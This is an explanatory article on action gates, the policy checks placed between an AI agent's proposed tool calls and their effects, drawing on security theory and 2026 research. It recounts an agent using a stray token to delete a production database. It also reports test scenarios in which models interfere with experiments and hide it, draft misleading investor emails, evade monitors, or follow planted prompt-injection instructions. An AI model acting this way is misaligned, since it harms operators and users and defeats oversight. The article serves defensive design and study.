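# Policy checks on an AI agent's actions at the point of execution

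## What an action gate is and where it sits

An action gate is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to allow it. An agent here means an AI model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software called the harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next action. The gate sits at the effector boundary, the point where a proposed action would change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a file. It does not retrain the model or read its internal state, so one gate can work with models from several developers.

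The idea comes from computer security in the early 1970s, when the threat was a program on a shared machine. It has returned because companies now give agents working credentials for live systems. A case from April 2026 shows how few checks there can be between a model's output and its effect.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, a string that a program presents to an outside service as proof of permission, and found one in an unrelated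 file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway that held the live data, which took one request and nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies off-site.

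Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run a mutation (a request that changes data) when an authenticated program called it. A check could have acted before the harness ran the agent's command or after the request reached Railway. At either point, it could have read the operation's name, volumeDelete, and the volume's identifier, and a lookup could have shown that the volume belonged to production. Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, but they did not stop this one.

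Railway's own fix was instead to make volume deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). The API still accepts the delete call, so this approach suits stored data but would not help with an email that has already reached a stranger.

### One turn of the loop

The place of the gate is easiest to see in a single turn of an agent.

1. The harness sends the model a body of text: instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and the results of earlier actions.
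2. The model writes a reply. Part of it may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness parses the call into a tool name and a set of values. Nothing outside the agent has changed so far.
4. The gate takes the parsed call and returns a verdict.
5. If the verdict is to allow, the harness runs the tool.
6. The result, or a notice of refusal, joins the text that the model receives at the next turn.

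Many harnesses have no step 4. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, it noted that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, covers finding and calling a tool but has no built-in point for checking the call against a policy. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) describes a harness designed around this step, in which the model proposes actions and only the host program authorizes their execution.

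*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the step as an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. The monitor suspends the tool call *t* and computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), the state the system would be in if the call ran, where *s* is the current state and Δ describes what each tool does. It then applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy blocks that state, the monitor discards *s′*, leaves *s* unchanged and sends the agent structured feedback so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state.

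A stricter design also limits what the model can propose. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the model must choose from a finite list of action types, a deterministic checker approves or rejects the choice, and a trusted adapter builds the real request. The model never writes a raw API call for a privileged tool. The PocketOS agent did write one, as a string inside a shell command. A gate would have had to read the arguments to catch the deletion, because the tool's name would have shown only a command line, which a coding agent uses constantly.

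### The gate as a function

Put compactly, a gate is a function:

*g*(tool, arguments, observed state, trace) → {allow, refuse, hold}

The tool and its arguments come from the model's proposal. The observed state is whatever the gate can look up itself, such as an order record. The trace is the sequence of actions and results that the gate has observed so far. Holding an action means keeping it waiting, usually for a person's approval. The policy is the set of rules that *g* applies.

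Published versions of this definition differ in what the gate takes as input and what it returns. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a gate as a computable function of the history, the proposed action and any scores from judge models (AI models that assess the action). The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. The history contains only actions that took effect, so it omits blocked ones. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds the agent's identity and a shared record of what other agents have done. In its framework, each policy returns a probability of violation instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold. *Trident* (2026) includes the hold verdict, where a call goes to the user if it passes a more basic policy and no task rule covers it.

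For example, a shop's customer-service agent might have a refund tool. The shop's policy limits total refunds on an order to what the customer paid, allows refunds only to the card that paid, and requires staff approval for any refund above $100. A customer bought a kettle for $80. Earlier in the conversation, the agent refunded $30 for a missing lid. Now the customer writes that the kettle leaks and asks for the money back. The model emits a refund call for $80 to the card on the order.

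The gate looks up the order record and finds that $80 was paid with that card. The call would pass if the gate checked only the arguments and the record, because the shop's record does not yet show the earlier $30 refund. The trace does show it, and another $80 would bring the total refunded to $110, so the gate refuses the call and returns a message giving $50 as the amount still refundable. The model proposes $50, the gate allows it, and the new refund is added to the trace. If the item had been a $240 coffee machine with no earlier refund, a call for the full price would have met the rules on amount and card, but the gate would have held it for staff.

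This policy doesn't check whether the kettle leaks. If the shop wants to require evidence of a fault, somebody has to write that rule and give the gate a record to check. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, states plainly that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks.

Now suppose the customer attaches a repair report that contains an instruction to send refunds for this order to a different account. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. It works because the model receives both the shop's instructions and a stranger's document as text and can't reliably tell which to follow. An attacker can plant instructions in documents, messages or tool results, and Microsoft also lists tool descriptions. If the model follows the planted instruction, it outputs a call with the wrong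 account. The gate doesn't have to recognize the injection to refuse the call, because the account is not the card that paid.

*Trident* describes a similar case. An agent looks up a caterer in trusted vendor records, and the record fixes which account may receive a payment and which address may receive mail. Instructions planted in an email then fail because the rules were written before anyone had read the email. However, this protects only the values that the rules check. If a false story led the model to refund $50 for a working kettle, the refund would go through as long as it went to the right card. A payment to a wrong address would also go through if the address came from a corrupted directory that the policy trusts. *Agenra* acknowledges this last limit in its own design.

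### Filters, prompts and logs

People often use the word "guardrail" for a filter that screens the text entering and leaving a model, for instance for personal data or abusive language. Tiwari (2026), in *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance*, argues that treating such a filter as agent safety is a category error, because the filter has no information about which service the text is about to call or which database it will write to. A tool call is also text, so a filter could search it for the word "delete", but the text may not show what would be deleted. The April request named its target only by an identifier beginning 3d2c42fb, which doesn't reveal whether the target is a scratch volume or one that a company's entire business depends on. Finding out requires a lookup, which is why the gate's inputs include observed state. Conversely, an action gate will let a model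 write a paragraph recommending that someone wipe a database, since the paragraph itself deletes nothing.

An instruction in the prompt is also different from an action gate, and PocketOS had several such instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science warns against taking this as a real confession, since models produce apologetic text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. Crane's conclusion does not depend on the confession: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A Microsoft test supports this conclusion. Across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, an agent with only written safety instructions had a violation rate of 26.67 percent,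 which the company reads as more than one adversarial scenario in four. The test was small and run in-house by a company that makes a gate, so the exact rate is not strong evidence, but any rate near it is far too high for a control that guards a production database.

The rule that the agent quoted concerned git commands, and deleting a Railway volume is not one. A gate enforcing exactly that rule would have allowed the request. Moving a rule from the prompt into code makes it binding but doesn't extend it to more actions.

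Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, shows that a working gate can be small. The harness of his personal assistant treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool is marked read-only. When the model calls a tool that can change data, the harness queues the call and shows it on the user's screen. If the user approves within ten minutes, the harness releases exactly that call, byte for byte. Lambert believes such a control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and it probably would have, because a command line is not a read-only tool and the default would have held the call for approval. But a coding agent under the same default would also stop for approval at every harmless command, and few developers would probably tolerate that.

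The record of the April deletion was good enough for Railway to publish the exact command, with the token removed, but a log cannot stop an action before it takes effect. Timing is central to the definition in *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the low-level operating-system requests behind an agent's tools. It intercepts and evaluates each request before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect, whereas a system that observes events can only react to them. A gate's own log is still useful. Tiwari notes that a jump in refused calls may be the first sign of a faulty policy, a misbehaving agent or an attack in progress.

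### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel reported to the US Air Force on the security of shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to use one machine at the same time, and some of them would be writing programs of their own. Keeping outsiders away was no defence against a hostile user with every right to log in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, put forward the concept of a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

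- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the checks, they protect nothing.
- It must run on every reference, without exception. Any program that escapes the checks has in effect become part of the security mechanism, and has to be just as tamper-proof and just as thoroughly tested.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

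Anderson used the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, to show how a real system fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program asked the operating system for a service such as input or output, the operating system did the work with that confinement switched off, so a class of references went unchecked. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to test completely. Several penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

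Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder made the demand that checks run every time a general design principle, complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, that means every action with an outside effect passes the gate. They also explained that a protection mechanism has to be simple because someone must inspect it line by line to find flaws that open unwanted access paths. Normal use doesn't reveal these flaws, since normal users don't attempt improper accesses. Their glossary includes a forerunner of the hold verdict, the "prescript", a rule to follow before access that leaves room for human judgment.

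The same scheme applies to an AI agent with little change, with the model's tool calls taking the place of the user's program. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) claims all three of Anderson's properties for a gate that checks every tool call without using an AI model to decide. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a monitor in a formal model of an agent, in which a denied request has no effect and the agent learns only that the call failed. Such work tends to assume that the hardest parts are already solved. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker cannot bypass the monitor, disable it or change its policy. Whoever deploys a gate has to make that true, which is difficult when a coding agent has a command line and can reach a stray access token.

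Even a sound monitor would not have been enough to protect PocketOS's data. Railway's API did check the April request, but the token was valid and carried account-wide access, the broadest kind that Railway issues. The study's second volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), noted that once the monitor is correct and tamper-proof, the remaining security concern is the authorizations themselves. Under the authorizations in force that Friday, a token made for editing domain names could also erase the company's data.

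## How gating differs from training a model or reading its internals

Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6 for safety and inspected its internals before Cursor ran it at PocketOS. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training that the company had overhauled since its Claude 4 models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes part of the pre-release audit. The agent still deleted the database. Training and inspection can still be useful despite this failure, since nobody can count the deletions that a better-trained model never attempts. Training changes how likely a model is to propose an action, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, may reveal a disposition before the model acts on it. A gate decides whether a proposed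 action takes effect.

### Fine-tuning, RLHF and interpretability

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Each example slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so that similar text becomes more likely. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. With transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these brought it to about 1 percent. A set one twenty-eighth that size, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well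 and did better on a broader test of behaviour. So training can change behaviour in situations very different from its examples, but developers have to find out by experiment which examples do this. Later training can also undo the gain. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), an overview of a research workshop, reports a proof by Bakman and colleagues that a model can pass every safety test and become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update, though the proof doesn't show that this is common.

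In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. The result depends on which situations the comparisons cover. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety data of this kind came from chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for chat models but not for agents. Adding tools to the training chats helped substantially, even when the user's request didn't need them. Models from several developers still fail in tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI lab whose agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference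 in 11. Only one of the other eleven models hid an intervention, and it did so once. The researchers had looked for scenarios that provoke failures and had refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model may interfere and hide it far less often in ordinary work.

Interpretability works from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something in the activations, such as an unsafe reply. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the activations indicated that the model was in a test but its output did not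 mention this. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. A gate could not detect these internal signs from a tool call.

Such readings are hard to confirm, and the written descriptions include invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that false statements about the model's processing are harder to catch than false statements about the input, which a reader can check against the transcript. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites a December 2025 post in which interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind acknowledged that most current methods have trouble with the behaviours that now matter most, including those of agents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability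 team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team had shifted from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms to work that could be used for safety sooner. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more.

Probes also tend to be tied to one model, so a new model may need newly labelled data, a new choice of layer to read and fresh validation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) made probes more portable by describing each activation by its distances to a shared set of reference examples. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their original performance above chance, but transfer failed for some tasks and models.

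| | Fine-tuning | RLHF | Interpretability | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The weights, toward example outputs | The weights, toward outputs that score well | Nothing by itself | Whether a proposed action takes effect |
| Access it needs | The weights or a developer's training service | The weights, plus many human judgments | The activations | The point where tools run, plus the records its rules refer to |
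| When it acts | Before deployment | Before deployment | In an audit or during a run, sometimes before any action | After the proposal and before the effect |
| Evidence it yields | Rates of behaviour on tests | Rates of behaviour on tests | Signals about internal state that need confirmation | A log of proposals, verdicts and rules |
| How it fails | The lesson doesn't extend to a new situation | The model learns what raters reward, which may differ from what they want | A probe misfires or a description is wrong | No rule covers the action, a record is wrong or the action bypasses the gate |
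| What a new model requires | New training and tests | New training and tests | New or revalidated probes | A check of the action format and new error measurements |

### Likelihood and permission

Let *p* be the probability that a model proposes a forbidden action when an opportunity arises, and *m* the gate's miss rate, the share of those actions it lets through. The probability of harm per opportunity is *p* × *m*. Training lowers *p*, and adding a gate lowers *m* from 1. Suppose *p* is 0.01, about the rate that Kutasov and colleagues reached on their temptation tests. With no gate, a hundred independent opportunities give a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful action. A gate that misses one forbidden action in twenty reduces this to about 5 percent.

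In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto describes the same difference in terms of authority. Alignment shapes a model's tendencies, whereas admissibility requires each action to fall under a mandate issued by a person or institution. A well-behaved model can still act without a mandate, for example by relying on an approval that has expired.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly, in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, that training by reward can only penalize a forbidden act, not rule it out. Their example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must keep other people's messages private. The reward can penalize disclosure, but it also counts the closed deal, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. The penalty also applies only when the disclosure is detected, so training cannot favour an agent that always complies over one that complies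 only when it would be caught. They propose instead to route every message to an unauthorized recipient through a gate, with a person deciding on exceptions. The agent then cannot send the message on its own, however large the gain.

This argument concerns what a reward can express. Baum and colleagues accept that a trained network might hold a rule more firmly than a penalty to be weighed against other rewards, and that fine-tuning on examples assigns no penalty. But they argue that tests could not identify such a model, because tests only show how a model behaves when someone is checking. This objection is strongest for a model with hidden intent and weaker for ordinary mistakes. An agent that confuses two storage volumes will probably do so whether or not anyone is watching, so its error rate in tests is useful evidence.

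Training and gating can also work together. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a gate's verdicts to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model attempted banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contained planted instructions. Yu then trained it to prefer successful runs without a forbidden call over runs with one, cutting off each bad example just after the call that the gate would refuse. On new tasks, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2 to 10.3 percent. When the bad examples were instead failed runs without a forbidden call, the share was 31.9 percent, so most of the drop came from using the gate's verdicts.

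Overall task success didn't fall, but in the one training run that Yu broke down by task type, the model went from completing 64.3 percent of the travel tasks that required a change to a record to completing none. About a tenth of runs still contained a forbidden call, so the gate remained necessary.

### *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*

A cheaper method, which PocketOS also used, is to write rules in text that the agent reads. Like training, this only changes what the model is likely to do. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent, and the rate ranged from 25 to 85 percent depending on the model. Violations persisted partly because the models did not have access to some of the facts the rules depended on.

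Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with enforced boundaries on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small software projects with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts, and registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before the first run.

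Three of the agents also faced four temptations:

- a service that refused access, with a forbidden older route still open;
- a destructive shortcut that an over-powerful access token made possible;
- a planted instruction to post an access token to another address;
- a planted recommendation to install an invented software package.

In these runs, the rules file included an extra rule about the boundary in question. For all but the software package, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate checked each web request against a fixed list of forbidden requests and used no AI model.

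Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests they sent in these attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dhuri wrote both the boundaries and the gate's list. It confirms that the gate stopped what was on its list, but Dhuri notes that the gate can't enforce a boundary that nobody can list in advance.

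The study does not show whether the rules file reduced attempts. Each boundary had 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 the registered plan required for a verdict, and a difference between 3 attempts and 2 could easily be chance. Dhuri had also planned to run the agents with and without the gate, both with the rules file and with no file, but a scripting error put all of these runs behind the gate, which removed the most useful comparison. Only the 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of them, and the service refused the requests in 3 of those 7.

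One result suggests that the rules file mattered. In all 5 runs without the file at the destructive boundary, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, it tried to use the token only once, and the gate blocked the attempt before the token reached the service. Five runs per condition are too few to establish whether the file made the difference.

The pooled rate of 5 in 90 also describes none of the agents well. All five attempts came from OpenCode, in 5 of its 30 gated runs, while Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in their combined 60. If the runs were independent, even zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 percent, which would mean many attempts a day at a company that runs an agent thousands of times daily.

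The rules file had a clearer effect on the quality of one agent's work. Codex CLI's code passed 99.0 percent of hidden tests without the file and only 67.7 percent with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule in the file was to require a unique key for any operation that might be retried, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Another was to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI required keys even when the task had not mentioned them, and the hidden tests never supplied one. Dhuri had not planned the conflict between the two rules and considers Codex CLI's reading defensible. A gate's policy can also contain a badly written rule, but a fixed check applies it the same way to every agent.

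### Three senses of "model-agnostic"

One gate can serve many models because its inputs are actions and records. In the shop from the previous section, a refund call contains an amount and a card, and the order record shows what the customer paid. Neither depends on which model wrote the call. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) go further and design their gate for any caller, including a faulty script or a person using the tools directly. But whether a gate is model-agnostic depends on whether the term refers to its mechanism, its interface or its measured error rates.

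The same gate can be used with any model, because a fixed rule returns the same verdict for the same call, record and trace, whichever model made the call. *NOMOS* (2026) runs its gate on two models, and *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) runs its gate on five.

The interface carries over only if actions keep their format. Suppose the shop's gate reads a refund amount in dollars and a new harness sends it in cents. The gate would read a $50 refund as $5,000 and refuse it. If the old harness used cents and the new one dollars, a $5,000 refund would look like $50 and might pass. In Dhuri's study, the gate could read requests from every agent it faced because they all used standard web requests, but Dhuri's program for analysing transcripts could read the tool calls of only two of the four agents. Companies often change the harness when they change models, so they need to recheck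 the format even if the policy stays the same.

Measured error rates do not carry over, because each model proposes a different mix of actions. Let *q*ₖ be the share of a model's forbidden proposals that belong to type *k*, and *m*ₖ the gate's miss rate for that type. The overall miss rate is

*m* = Σ *q*ₖ*m*ₖ

If a gate's rules are fixed, a new model can change every *q*ₖ while each *m*ₖ stays the same. Suppose the shop's gate stops every refund to a wrong card but misses every refund for a kettle that works. Over a month, one model proposes 90 refunds to wrong cards and 10 for working kettles, so the gate misses 10 of 100, or 10 percent. The shop then switches to a model that resists planted instructions better and proposes only 10 refunds to wrong cards, but still 10 for working kettles. The gate now misses 10 of 20, or 50 percent, although it has not changed and the shop loses no more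 money than before.

Yu's experiment shows a similar shift, with the same gate intervening in 39.2 percent of runs with the original model and 8.8 percent after training. Changes can also go the other way. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmotz and colleagues in which ten commercial agents faced a monitor that prohibited an operation their task required. Nine evaded it at least once, and evasion generally increased with reasoning effort. That monitor was a trained model, so the result is weaker evidence about fixed rules, but a more capable agent could also find more gaps in a fixed policy. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure its gate's error rates again.

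### The best case for each approach

Another simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows how the approaches could handle different parts of the same problem. GPT-5.5 runs on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company. He asks it to tell investors that $180,000 remains to be shared out. The files show a $35,000 transfer to his own account and a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until she approves the figure. The model sends notices to 11 investors. When one asks why the figure looks low, it drafts a reply that attributes this to ordinary closing costs and leaves out the transfer.

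A gate could have held the notices. The lawyer's instruction amounts to a rule about whether an approval is on record, and the founder's explanations would not have changed the result of that check. The gate would have needed the rule and a way to recognize a notice, such as a dedicated tool for sending one. Gates work best in cases like this, where people can specify the restricted action in advance and a record shows whether it is allowed. Baum and colleagues give other examples, including deleting data, transferring funds and tampering with oversight.

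Stricter rules can also stop useful work. In simulations by Sigdel and Baral, the strictest policy blocked 68.1 percent of unsafe actions, but task success fell from 35.6 percent with no policy to 6.7 percent. The simulations replayed recorded calls without a model. The loss might be smaller in real use, where an agent could try a permitted alternative after a refusal.

The reply to the investor is a much harder case for a gate. It is an ordinary email to a permitted recipient, and it misleads through what it omits. No rule about recipients, amounts or approvals would catch it. A model could prevent it by recognizing the deception and declining to write the reply, as GPT-5.5 sometimes could. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice because the figure would materially understate the payout.

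Training has its clearest advantage over gating in preventing dishonesty. Nobody can list every way to mislead an investor, but people can write examples of honest conduct that include the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from fine-tuning on examples of this kind. RLHF requires even less from people, since a rater can recognize the more honest of two replies without being able to define honesty. Baum and colleagues also leave manipulation and misleading framing to trained dispositions under human oversight.

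Many of the rules developers already write may need this kind of judgment. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and estimated that only about 4 to 16 percent of their security rules had a matching built-in control. A custom gate could probably enforce more, because Yan counted only built-in controls.

Interpretability could help determine whether GPT-5.5 recognized that it was helping to conceal fraud. The model never wrote that it did, and the transcript leaves the question open. Lynch and colleagues explain that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and continues. If probes or other tools could reliably tell these cases apart, developers would know whether they should teach the model to spot fraud or whether they should find out why it went ahead. They might learn this in an audit before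 release, when a gate would have no action to check.

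## Which rules a gate can enforce

The shop's gate could cap refunds because the trace listed the earlier ones, and each new refund either stayed within the cap or exceeded it. Some rules are not broken by any particular action, so a gate has no action to refuse. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties.

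A safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite point in a trace, after which nothing can undo it. Let *P* be the set of all runs, finite or infinite, that comply with the rule. The rule is a safety property if every run σ outside *P* has a step *i* such that

σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ. The refund cap qualifies, because once the shop has paid out too much, no later action makes the run compliant.

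### Schneider's argument

Schneider's monitors observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program if the next step would break the rule. The theorem follows from three limits on such a monitor:

1. It observes only the run in progress. The rule must therefore classify each run on its own, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs.
2. It has no access to the future. Suppose the trace so far breaks the rule but a later action would repair it. The program might end before that action, so the monitor has to halt it now, which also prevents the repaired run. The monitor can avoid this mistake only if a broken trace stays broken whatever follows.
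3. It must act after a finite number of steps. If no finite part of a run breaks the rule, the monitor never reaches a step at which to halt.

Together, these conditions make the rule a safety property, but monitors cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time continues to pass. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent the violation.

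When an action gate refuses an action, it usually lets the agent continue. Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can try another step, and found that they can't enforce any additional rules. The limit therefore also applies to gates.

### Sending nothing outside after reading a secret

Suppose a company's agent can read a secret file about a merger, and the rule is to send nothing outside the company after reading it. This is a safety property, adapted from one of Schneider's examples. A gate can enforce it with an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as actions occur. Two states are enough:

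```
             reads the secret
  CLEAN  ----------------------->  EXPOSED
    |                                 |
  stays CLEAN on                    stays EXPOSED on any action
  any other action                  except sending outside
```

The automaton has no move for sending something outside from the exposed state, so the gate refuses that action. A five-step trace shows how it works:

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
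|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public price list | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| 2 | Email the price list to a customer | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| 3 | Read the merger file | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
| 4 | Save a summary in an internal folder | Exposed | Allow | Exposed |
| 5 | Email the customer a meeting time | Exposed | Refuse | Exposed |

The gate refuses step 5 even though a meeting time may reveal nothing, because the rule ignores what the message contains.

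The automaton also depends on a definition of sending that covers every way to send a message. Schneider warns that a system may offer many, some of them buried deep inside it. For an AI agent, a web search counts as sending, because the query goes to an outside server.

### A receipt for every refund

Suppose the shop's rule is that a receipt must eventually follow every refund. If the agent has refunded $50 and sent no receipt, it has not yet broken the rule, because its next action could be to send one. The same is true a hundred actions later. No finite trace can show that the agent has broken the rule, so the rule is not a safety property.

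*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no gate can enforce a rule of this kind when a payment is irreversible. The proof requires a gate to be sound, meaning that it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a compliant run. A gate that allows the refund is not sound, because the agent may never send the receipt and by then the money is gone. A gate that refuses the refund is not transparent, because it also blocks an agent that would have sent the receipt.

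The shop could instead adopt the rule that after a refund, the agent may do nothing else until it sends the receipt. This is a safety property, and the gate enforces it by refusing every other action until then. Schneider gives a similar rule for a seller who, once a customer has paid, may only provide the service. Both the seller and the agent can comply by stopping altogether, so the shop's latest refund may never get a receipt, though all earlier ones will have theirs.

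A deadline also turns "eventually" into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for traffic rules. One example requires a self-driving car to start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The monitor counts down 100 steps of a tenth of a second, cancels the countdown if the car moves, and records a violation if time runs out. The monitor can therefore detect the violation, but a gate that only refuses actions could not prevent it, because the car can break the rule by standing still. Such a gate also could not enforce a receipt deadline set in minutes, because the agent can miss it by doing nothing. It can enforce a deadline measured in the agent's own actions. If the receipt is still unsent, the gate can refuse the tenth action after a refund unless that action sends it.

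### Messages that do not depend on the secret

The company with the merger file may not want to ban all outside email. Its real concern is probably that outgoing messages should not depend on the secret, and a harmless meeting time would satisfy that rule. But one trace cannot show whether a message depends on the secret. Suppose the merger is going ahead, and two agents each read the file and propose a day for a meeting:

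| | If the merger is on | If the merger is off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A proposes | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Agent B proposes | Tuesday | Thursday |

Agent A's message reveals nothing, but anyone who knows the pattern can learn the file's contents from agent B's. In the actual run, both agents read the same file and write "Tuesday", so a gate receives the same trace from both.

Schneider argues more formally that if a rule judges each run on its own, removing possible runs can never cause a violation, because the remaining runs still comply. But removing runs can break the rule about the secret. Suppose an agent might propose Tuesday or Thursday whatever the file contains, so the day reveals nothing. If we remove the runs that pair "merger on" with Thursday and "merger off" with Tuesday, the day reveals whether the merger is on.

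A gate can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the company wants. The ban on sending anything after reading the file works as long as reading it is the only way its contents can reach the agent. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks use stricter rules of this kind. Such rules also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case a rule could prevent every leak by forbidding everything.

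### Edit automata

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the sequence of actions as well as stop it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress actions, insert actions or do both. An edit automaton, which can do both, could enforce the original receipt rule by withholding the refund while reporting to the agent that it went through. The automaton would release the refund, and then the receipt, only when the agent sends the receipt.

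A second paper by the same researchers, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proves that this method works for a class of rules called renewal properties. An infinite run complies with such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The automaton withholds actions until the sequence so far complies, then releases them together. The proof also requires that the empty run complies and that a program can decide whether any finite run complies. Renewal properties include every safety property and some other rules, such as one that requires every non-empty run to include an audit at some point.

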